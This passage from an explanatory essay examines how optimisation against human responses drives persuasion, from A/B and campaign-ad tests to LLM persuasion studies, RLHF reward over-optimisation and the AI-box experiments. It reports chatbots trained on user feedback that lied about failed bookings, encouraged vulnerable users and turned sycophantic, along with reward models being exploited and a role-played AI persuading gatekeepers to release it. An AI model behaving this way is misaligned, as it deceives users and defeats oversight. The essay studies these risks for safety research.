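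They applied this to about 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, which averaged some 20 million users each. They estimated that effects twice as large were only two to four times rarer. They concluded that Bing's experiments were larger than necessary and that the company should test more ideas. A later version of the paper, quoted in Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing*, attributes 74.8% of Bing's gains to the top 2% of ideas. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) mentions similar patterns at Facebook and eBay.

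These are improvements to products, and a change that makes a search engine more useful does not exploit anyone. In the model, a company can also adopt every idea that works, whereas someone trying to persuade a person usually needs one good message. Still, the result is a reason to doubt estimates of persuasion that assume a bell curve. If one message in 1,000 were exceptional, an archive of 600 messages would more likely than not contain none.

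Most effects in other large collections of experiments have been small. In 4,964 experiments on website design, the average effect was almost exactly zero, with a standard deviation of 0.043 standard units. If individual responses have a standard deviation of 25 points, the effects have a standard deviation of about one point, half of what the table assumes.

The Upworthy Research Archive contains thousands of headline tests that the news site Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015. Its editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and then tested the most promising on visitors. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 22,743 of these trials, with about 105,000 variations, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. The overall click rate was about 1.5%, so each such word added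 roughly one click for every 2,800 times a headline appeared. Tests on a single reader could not have revealed such a small effect, but a site with millions of readers can find and use it without any theory of why bad news attracts people.

### Campaign advertisements

Political campaigns already search for persuasive messages in this way. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) draws on every relevant experiment that American campaigns ran on one testing platform, Swayable, during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive covers 617 video advertisements, all on the Democratic side, and over 500,000 respondents. Respondents watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then said how likely they were to vote for a candidate. Because the archive is complete, neither the researchers nor the campaigns could leave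 out the failures.

They separated real differences between advertisements from the noise in each test. The last two columns of the table below show the selection formula's results for those differences, again with 25-point noise and 100,000 people.

| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation of true effects | Gain from best of 10 | Gain from best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 2.1 points | 3.1 points |
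| 2020, below the presidency | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

The *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrected the 2018 figure from the 1.5 points in the article's text to 1.4. All three spreads are smaller than the 2 points assumed earlier. In the presidential race, the differences were so small that testing 100 advertisements would have gained less than testing ten. Campaigns also tested each advertisement on far fewer than 10,000 people. The presidential tests used an average of 717 people per advertisement, which gives a correlation of only about 0.3 between measured and true effects, no better than the weak surrogate.

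Small differences can still be valuable to a campaign. An advertisement one standard deviation above average is about 50% more effective than an average one, and a campaign can show it to millions of people. In simulations by Hewitt and colleagues, testing gained a Senate campaign with a $5 million media budget about 15,200 votes, on top of the 25,000 its advertising would have gained without testing. With a $1 million budget, testing added about 1,600 votes to 5,000. The larger campaign gained proportionally more because it could afford to run more tests and show the winning advertisement more often.

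To see whether campaigns could predict what works without testing, research assistants rated the advertisements on features that academics and campaign staff consider important, such as negative tone, use of facts, target emotions and who delivered the message. Only one of the 39 comparisons across elections found a feature with a significant effect in the same direction every time. This was for "pushier" advertisements, which made viewers like a candidate more in both 2020 datasets. They did not consistently change how people intended to vote.

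Past trials can only partly replace new ones. People were alike enough that an advertisement had broadly similar effects on men and women, and advertisements that did well in a first test tended to do well when other researchers retested them six months later. But features that predicted success in 2018 often failed to do so in 2020. An optimiser that relies on trials may therefore have to keep repeating them as circumstances change.

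These effects are much less certain to carry over from a survey to real life. A survey respondent has agreed to watch the advertisement and answers immediately afterwards. To allow for this, Hewitt and colleagues assumed that effects in the field are about 100 times smaller. A one-point gain in a survey would then add about 100 votes for every million viewers. They also assumed that all advertisements lose the same proportion of their effect, so the one that does best in the survey also does best on television. As far as they know, nobody has tested this.

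The political scientists Kalla and Broockman examined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising. In general elections between a Republican and a Democrat, contact almost always failed to persuade meaningful numbers of voters. Voters in such elections already know which party they prefer and hear from both sides, so even a message that does well in a survey may persuade few of them.

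### Conversations with language models

Unlike an advertisement, a conversation can adapt to the person. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of AI persuasion so far, combined such conversations with data from tens of thousands of other people. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants and covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. Some people took part more than once, so there were 42,357 unique participants.

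British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to move them towards a set position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation.

They then trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a possible reply would change a user's mind. In later conversations, the language model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model chose the one to send. Trials on other people thus replaced testing every draft on the same person, which would have required resetting that person between drafts.

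The table lists what each change added to the persuasive effect. The average effects before these changes were mostly between 7 and 11 points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | +3.5 points |
| Reward model with open models | +2.3 points |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, against a basic instruction | +2.3 points |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | +1.6 points |
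| Reward model with commercial models | +0.6 points |
| Personalisation | +0.4 points |

The reward model made a small open model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with limited computing power could therefore get much of the benefit of a larger model from data about other people. The reward model helped commercial models less, perhaps because their draft replies were more alike (a smaller $t$ in the selection formula), which left even a good judge less to choose from.

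Training models to imitate the roughly 9,000 most persuasive conversations had no significant effect on persuasion, perhaps partly because of noise. If approaches have a standard deviation of 2 points and individual responses one of 25, the outcome of a single conversation correlates with the quality of its approach at only 0.08. Many of the most successful conversations would then have succeeded because the person was unusually receptive.

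The small effect of personalisation helps show whether trials on other people can replace trials on a particular person. In the first experiment, the models were given only a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. In the later ones, the researchers added age, gender, party and other details, and trained the models or the reward model to use them. None of these methods added more than one point. Hackenburg and colleagues say this supports theories that people respond in similar ways to the same political arguments. If those theories are right, an optimiser loses little by learning from other people, at least on political issues.

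Feedback from the person being persuaded may still matter. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A conversation lets the model answer the person's own objections, but it also takes longer and contains more arguments, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference comes from answering objections.

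The number of factual claims was the best predictor of success. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points, and the instruction to use facts and evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. This looks more like giving reasons than exploiting a weakness, although people can be swayed by a long list of claims they have no time to check.

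Many of those claims were wrong. Overall, the fact-checking system rated 81% of claims as accurate, but changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The reward model lowered accuracy in open models by 2.2 percentage points, although nobody had trained it to favour false claims.

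The falsehoods may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a side effect of producing as many claims as possible. The inaccuracy matters either way, because selecting for persuasion alone does not penalise it.

To estimate the combined effect, Hackenburg and colleagues used part of their data to predict the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, training and personalisation. They then measured the results in conversations they had held back, to avoid choosing combinations that had only done well by chance. The best combinations moved people by 15.9 points and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 9.4 points and 16% for the average combination. The gain of 6.5 points is larger than any in the first table,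 so combinations of models and instructions evidently differ more in persuasiveness than campaign advertisements do.

Such trials are usually criticised for measuring what people say minutes after a conversation. When the researchers contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, or between three and four points of the initial effect of about nine. The change lasted, but it was measured through survey answers rather than votes or purchases, though a 2026 comparison with expert persuaders also measured donations of real money.

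Selecting messages by people's immediate answers may favour the wrong ones. One message might have a strong effect that fades within a week, while another has a weaker effect that lasts. The first would look better in a ten-minute trial. Longer trials avoid this mistake, but each round of an adaptive search then takes weeks instead of minutes.

Participants also knew they were in a study and were paid to take part. They only had to complete two turns to be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven, so many were evidently willing to continue. Hackenburg and colleagues still doubt that people outside surveys will voluntarily sit through long political discussions packed with claims. The most capable models they tested, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, date from early 2025 and have since been replaced, so the absolute effects are also out of date.

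### Recommender systems

A recommender system, which chooses posts or videos for each user, can keep a trial running indefinitely without recruiting participants. It treats each item it shows as a query and the user's clicks and viewing time as the response. Such systems typically pool responses from all their users. If people who watched one cooking video often watched a second, the system can recommend the second to a newcomer who has watched only the first. As more responses come in, it adjusts its predictions and tries new items, similar to the adaptive search described above.

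It also gets far more queries from each person than a fraudster could. Someone who scrolls through 200 posts a day answers 73,000 queries a year. Users rarely end contact as the person in the detection example did, because they don't see a dull video as an attack. They skip it, and the system uses the skip to decide what not to show next.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a social media algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by changing its users than by serving them as they are. People with extreme views may be easier to predict, so the algorithm would have an incentive to make users more extreme. But as Carroll and colleagues cautioned, a system may not act on an incentive, and a shift in someone's views over several years is hard to trace to any one recommendation.

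Experiments have found smaller and more mixed effects. In 2023 Andrew Guess and colleagues reported on a study that gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users chronological feeds instead of algorithmic ones for three months around the 2020 American election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes did not change measurably. In 2020 Hunt Allcott and colleagues found that people who gave up Facebook for four weeks were somewhat happier and less polarised on political issues, but knew less about the news.

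A more targeted change had a clearer effect on attitudes. In an experiment reported in 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, so that some saw more posts hostile to the other party and some saw fewer. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale.

These experiments cannot rule out the larger claim. They changed the feeds of a limited number of long-time users for weeks or months, while most other users and everyone who wrote posts stayed on the usual system. If recommendations change what politicians and journalists write, or shift opinion slowly over a decade, comparing two groups of users on the same platform will miss most of the effect.

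The contrast between time and attitudes in the 2020 election study fits what the feeds were optimised for. Platforms had tuned them for years to keep people watching, and removing that tuning made a large difference to how long people stayed. Nobody had tuned the feeds to produce a particular political opinion. Doing so would require regularly measuring what users believe, and clicks are a very poor measure of that.

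## Does training on human ratings get round the limits?

Chatbot developers ask people, known as raters, to judge which of two answers is better, then train the chatbot to write the kind of answer that raters prefer. Nobody can reset the raters, but most of the feedback in training comes from a reward model, which predicts their preferences and which an optimiser can query as often as needed.

### From ratings to a score

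The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A language model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater chooses the better one. Developers collect thousands of these comparisons and train the reward model to give every answer a score $r$ that predicts the choices. They usually assume that

$$P(\text{rater prefers } a \text{ to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

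Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 means a 73% chance.

The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so the training maximises

$$E[r] - \lambda K, \qquad K = \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

Here $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model gives answer $x$, $\pi_0(x)$ is the same probability before this training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The drift $K$, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero for an unchanged model and grows as the model more often gives answers it used to give rarely. The reward model was trained on more ordinary answers, so its scores are most reliable when the drift is small.

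The reward model stands in for the raters but has none of their protections. It gives the thousandth flattering answer the same score as the first, and developers can copy it and compute how each change to an answer would change the score (the gradient). Training normally uses only the scores, but Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, also used gradients to search for strings of text that a reward model rates highly. The raters gave their judgements beforehand, so if one of them later tires of flattery, the earlier ratings that favoured it are still in the data.

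### Errors that raters share

Errors that most raters share do not cancel out in the reward model's training data, as opposing preferences can. If half the raters like a confident tone and the other half dislike it equally, the reward model learns no preference for or against it.

Suppose raters prefer a correct answer to an otherwise equal incorrect one 70% of the time. The reward model then scores correct answers $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ higher. Suppose also that a confident tone, an invented statistic and a compliment each win 60% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers. Each then adds $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ to the score. If these effects add up, a wrong answer with all three scores 0.37 more than a correct one with none, so training will favour it.

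Raters may never have seen an answer with all three. If the effects add up in people as they do in the reward model, 59% of raters will prefer the wrong answer, and new ratings will reinforce the reward model's error. But people may find so much charm suspicious and reject the answer. In that case only the reward model overrates it, and developers can correct the error by showing such answers to raters and retraining on the new ratings.

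*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that fooling people is harder than fooling the reward model, because training responds only to the reward model and any exploit found in training still has to work on people. Fooling people is also more harmful, because when an answer fools only the reward model, people can see that it looks bad and reject it.

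### How far optimisation can push the score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimised too far against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on about 90,000 of its labels. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and used the large one to check whether the answers had improved.

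They tried two methods. One was reinforcement learning. In the other, called best-of-$n$, the language model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. This produces a drift of $K = \log n - (n-1)/n$. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, the true gain $R$ closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model's errors take over. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For best-of-$n$ with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, which are invented values, the formula gives:

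| Answers drafted | Drift $K$ | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |
| 100 million | 17.4 | 0.69 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few drafts. Beyond about 1,400 drafts, the reward model's score for the chosen answer keeps rising while the answer gets worse, which is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after testing up to 1,000 drafts, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

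Larger reward models and more comparisons allowed more useful optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. The penalty on drift did not improve the results in these experiments. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although the researchers warned that this might depend on their settings.

The formula for reinforcement learning also gives an estimate of what fresh ratings are worth. If developers split the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model for each, the true gain rises by

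$$\beta d \log k$$

With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.3$ and $d = 10$, one round gives a gain of 3.1 and four rounds give 7.3. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when the rounds become too short.

In these experiments the large reward model's scores were correct by definition, so it had no errors to exploit. The curves therefore describe only answers that exploit the smaller reward models. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that real raters may also choose answers that only appear to be what they want, an effect their experiments could not capture.

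Newer methods such as direct preference optimisation skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, but this does not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4 judged the answers. The language model can still learn the wrong lesson from a limited number of comparisons, for example that longer answers are better.

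Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model, in which the quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. However the developers use $M$ comparisons, the average gain cannot exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

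where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once the drift $K$ passes the second term, further optimisation cannot raise this limit, and only more ratings can. But ratings raise it very slowly. Doubling the limit would take roughly the fourth power of the number of comparisons, for example a trillion instead of a thousand.

They tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters, with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, even after they added enough noise to flip about a third of the judgements. For the smallest reward models, $\log M$ fitted about equally well. The theory also assumes that developers choose all the comparisons in advance, so it does not cover new ratings collected during training.

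"Quality" here means whatever the raters would approve of, deserved or not, so the result also limits how well an optimiser can learn to win approval it doesn't deserve. The optimiser can query the reward model any number of times, but all the reward model's information about the raters comes from a limited number of ratings. More ratings relax this limit, which improves the training if the raters judge well but makes the optimiser better at exploiting them if they don't.

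### Rare errors with enormous scores

Kwa and colleagues examined what happens when a few of a reward model's errors are enormous. They wrote its score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true quality of an answer and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

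Suppose the original model gives answers with an error above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$. A trained model could behave as before, except that it gives such answers with probability $10/t$. Each of these answers adds more than $t$ to the score, so the average score rises by about 10 or more. The table shows how much drift this rise requires, and compares it with the drift for a light-tailed error, where the original probability is $e^{-t}$.

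| Error $t$ | Share of such answers after training | Drift, heavy tail | Drift, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the model can gain its 10 points almost without drifting, by giving an absurd answer once in 100,000 times while its other answers get no better. A penalty on drift does little to prevent this. By contrast, Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and there is no limit to how good an answer can be, relaxing the penalty raises true quality without limit.

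The theorem shows that such models exist but does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, whose scores mostly seemed light-tailed, and their gradient-based search found no useful exploit. A model that output the search's best string 1% of the time would drift by about 13 and raise its average score by less than 0.03.

If errors are light-tailed, it is puzzling that Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors depend on quality. For example, a reward model might score outstanding answers exactly but misjudge mediocre ones by a wide margin in either direction. The highest scores would then go to mediocre answers.

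Fresh ratings should help correct enormous errors in the reward model's scores. A rater who only picks the better of two answers cannot award a million points, so a score like that must come from the reward model's extrapolation. Raters who saw the absurd answer that got this score would presumably vote it down, but they are unlikely to see it if the model being trained gives it only once in 100,000 times.

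### Does the training fool real people?

Wen and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. They hired 35 people to judge the arguments and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had three minutes for each argument and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgements.

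For the questions, the researchers trained against two reward models. One had learned from people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from chatbot users' general preferences. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed two simple tests, because people tended to check programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Wrong judgements, before and after training | Incorrect outputs accepted, before and after |
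|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The evaluators approved the trained models' output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, although it was hardly more correct. With the specific reward model, their judgements were less accurate than chance. They did not seem to be trying less hard, since they used their full three minutes on arguments with or without the training and spent slightly longer on the trained models' programs.

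The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests, which were not used in training. When the researchers instead rewarded a model for being correct, it improved at the task and misled people far less often.

These numbers are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, ran it again and found no evidence for the original claims. The evaluators may really have been misled, but by models from a faulty training process, so the result is weak evidence about normal training. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an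 incentive to mislead people.

One of these critics, Micah Carroll, had also co-led a study of that incentive, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). In it, a small language model, Llama-3-8B, talked to simulated users who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it on these ratings, let it talk to more users, and repeated the process. Other language models stood in for people as the users, and the researchers could reset these stand-ins after every conversation.

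In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway. The chatbot had already been through ordinary safety training, but harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training.

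In another setting, users told the chatbot about problems such as a temptation to use drugs. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This is hard to catch by spot checks, because if 2% of conversations are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none. The trained models also often scored no worse than before on standard tests for toxic language and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

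The experiment made targeting easy because the researchers had asked for descriptions that implied the gameable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the other users were independent. Real users seldom reveal this so clearly at the start. But the model learned to link these descriptions to gameability without being told to look for vulnerable people, and a real chatbot has far more conversations from which to learn subtler signs.

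A milder version of the problem occurred with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

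OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and users in A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. More ratings of the same kind would probably not have helped, because users liked the individual answers. People objected once they saw the pattern across many conversations. So raters who are fooled by single answers can still notice the problem when they see more answers or ask a different question. OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

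*When AI Persuades* (Fan, Zhang and Yuan, 2026) tested how well people can judge wrong answers that come with a good explanation. Each of 205 people saw 40 questions with an AI system's answers and explanations. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model wrote the explanations in specified styles that combined different kinds of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. Another language model estimated how trustworthy each explanation would seem, and the researchers removed the lowest-scoring ones. This was a modest search using a surrogate for human judgement. The researchers did not use people's responses to optimise the explanations.

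Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. In the roughly 65% of cases where they said they had relied on the explanation, average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. When they relied on what they already knew, it was 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. People probably relied on the explanation mainly when they did not know the answer, which makes the first comparison less alarming. But raters are often in that position too, and these participants could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones by the explanation alone.

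Explanations with citations or statistics and a neutral tone tended to do best, while flattery and emotional language did worse. The GPT-4o update might suggest the opposite, perhaps because people want different things from a factual answer than from a conversation about their own plans. The ranking of particular styles is unreliable because there were 126 combinations and only about 65 ratings for each, so much of the winners' lead was probably due to chance.

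### Is the overseer under attack by construction?

Many plans for making AI systems safe use a second system, such as a reward model, to train or check the main one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that if the second system supplies the training signal, the main system can score well by exploiting the second system's errors, so training rewards it for doing so. A tool that only inspects the finished system is less likely to be exploited, because training never rewards the main system for fooling it.

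FAR.AI doubted that reward models would become hard to fool as they became more capable, because its researchers had trained an adversary to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary used less than 14% of the computing power that had gone into training KataGo, yet it won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. FAR.AI's subjective estimate was that there was only a 20% chance of anyone solving this kind of vulnerability before AI transforms the world.

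A critic replied that the reward model only has to be accurate about the answers that the language model currently gives, not withstand every attack. When training finds an exploit, the bad answers turn up among those shown to raters, who mark them down, and the next reward model no longer has that weakness. A fragile reward model therefore requires more ratings, but larger models seemed to need fewer. Companies were already using the method successfully.

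FAR.AI replied that the number of ratings needed might become impractical. If a correction generalises well, a few examples fix a class of errors, but otherwise raters may have to see most exploits one by one. Adversarial training works similarly, and it has made image classifiers harder to fool without making them safe. The number of ratings needed may also grow. Bringing out a skill a language model already has takes little training, but teaching it to do something better than any human might take much more, and the optimiser could find new exploits faster than raters can correct them.

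The formula for repeated rounds supports the critic's argument, since four rounds more than doubled the gain in the example. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that a large stock of old ratings is a poor substitute for fresh ones, because its value grows so slowly. Neither result comes from human raters or shows how many fresh ratings a much more capable system would need.

The critic and FAR.AI's side also disagreed about how much damage an exploited reward model would do. The critic expected little more than a worse product, which the company would notice early and want to fix. FAR.AI's side worried that even a temporary reward for bad behaviour might teach a system something that later training would not remove, and that the system might get better at hiding it instead. The GPT-4o case partly fits the critic's view because OpenAI withdrew the update within days, but the commercial signals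 had been favourable until the release.

The critic's argument depends on raters recognising bad answers, and he accepted that people would have to resist the AI system's attempts to fool them. In the study of explanations, people's own knowledge protected them best, but they relied on it for only about a fifth of the wrong answers. Raters will be able to use their own knowledge less often as AI systems answer questions that fewer people could answer themselves.

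## Could a far more capable system succeed at the first attempt?

Surrogates, trials on many people and human ratings all use data about how people respond to make up for the lack of access to a person's mind. A far more capable system might need much less such data. Engineers understand steel and concrete well enough to build a bridge that stands the first time, without testing many versions. A system that understood people equally well might succeed in its first conversation with a stranger.

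People who argue about this often have different claims in mind. The strongest is that such a system could persuade anyone of anything, in which case no arrangement that relies on human judgement would be safe. A much more plausible claim is that it could persuade most people of some things. The most plausible is that it could persuade one suitable person of one thing, which human fraudsters already do and which can be enough to cause great harm.

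### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, set out to answer people who thought operators could safely keep such a system in a sealed computer. The system could only exchange text with the operators, and they could always refuse to let it out. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI in a private chat while a sceptic played the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and he would pay the gatekeeper a small sum if he failed to persuade them to let him out.

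Yudkowsky played Nathan Russell for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July. Both let him out. The players had agreed beforehand only on the minimum time and on secrecy, and Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second game. Under these, the AI player may lie and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but can't offer the gatekeeper anything in real life. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist in any way, including stubbornness.

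Some of the rules favour the AI player, who decides the result of any test, so a gatekeeper who demands a cure for cancer receives one that works. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the game skips ahead a week, and the gatekeeper can't talk to friends in the meantime. These rules make the game easier for the AI than a real escape in some ways, but it is harder in others because the AI player is only human.

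Yudkowsky later reported that he played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two. Three wins in five games would be compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample. They were not, because Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who proposed this kind of confinement and said they could not imagine how even a superhuman AI would persuade them.

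The players may reveal the outcome but not what they said, unless both agree. Yudkowsky set this rule because he thinks sceptics who read a transcript would insist that it would not have worked on them. He may be right, but the secrecy also hides why the gatekeepers gave in. A gatekeeper might release the AI because a surprising result would make people take the danger more seriously. That could be a good reason in a game, but it would not persuade anyone guarding a real system. If both players agreed, a trusted third party could read the logs and report on them.

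Other people have repeated the game. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, reports one game as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage then changed the rules, partly because the original ones let a gatekeeper type "k" after every message without reading it. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is another player's account of losing. Players probably write up surprising results more often than dull ones, so these reports are weak evidence of how often the AI wins.

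Yudkowsky calls the results of his AI-box experiments "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they do show that people can overestimate their own resistance to persuasion. At least some gatekeepers who could not imagine giving in did so within one conversation with a human opponent. This supports the claim that a capable system could persuade one suitable person of one thing. It doesn't show that the same people would have released a real AI, since they had almost nothing to lose in the experiment.

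### Weaknesses nobody knows about

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), written with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that people would lose control of superhuman AI by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Part of their case is that minds have weaknesses their owners don't know about, so a person's confidence in their own judgement is little protection. In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 6*, they call trying to contain such a system "a dicey affair".

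In vision, a search can succeed at the first attempt if it has a good enough model of human perception. Gaziv and colleagues found modest changes to a photograph of a dog that would make people see a frog, without first testing any changes on people. People could not have discovered this weakness by introspection. Nobody has shown the same for considered decisions. By analogy with machine learning, though, human judgement may be reliable in only a small fraction of possible situations, in which case such weaknesses should be common.

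A system that understood people perfectly would be better at choosing the best message, but only from the messages that exist. In the earlier calculation, a weak surrogate gained 2.9 points by choosing among a million messages. With perfect predictions, the gain from the same million would be 9.7 points, and choosing among a billion billion messages would raise it only to about 18.

The gains are this modest only if the effects of messages follow a bell curve. If people have a hidden weakness, a message could have an effect far outside that curve, and a system with perfect understanding would find that message without any trials. The dispute is therefore partly about whether people are vulnerable to such messages, since no amount of intelligence will find one if none exist.

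A different argument is that most people may be susceptible to some skilled persuader, even though no salesperson, politician or cult leader persuades everyone. If so, a system that could imitate all these persuaders and choose the right one for each listener would persuade most people without using any technique that humans lack.

Suppose each of 20 persuaders would win over 10% of people, independently of the others. The share of people that at least one of them would win over is

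$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

But if all 20 persuaders persuade the same credulous tenth of the population, combining them adds nothing. The system would also have to know which persuader to imitate. If it chose at random, its first attempt would succeed only 10% of the time. The argument therefore supports the claim about most people only if the system can read strangers very well.

Sceptics also doubt that famous persuaders are as exceptional as they look. Successful politicians have mostly risen to power once or twice, in circumstances that suited them. Salespeople owe much of their success to finding the right customers and making many attempts, and hypnosis seems to work mainly on people who want it to. If the sceptics are right, these persuaders' apparent gift may largely be luck and a good match with their audience.

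### Reasons to expect resistance

In a 2023 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, the economist Bryan Caplan said that no intelligence in the universe could construct ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he said. The interviewer, who was much more worried about AI than Caplan, agreed.

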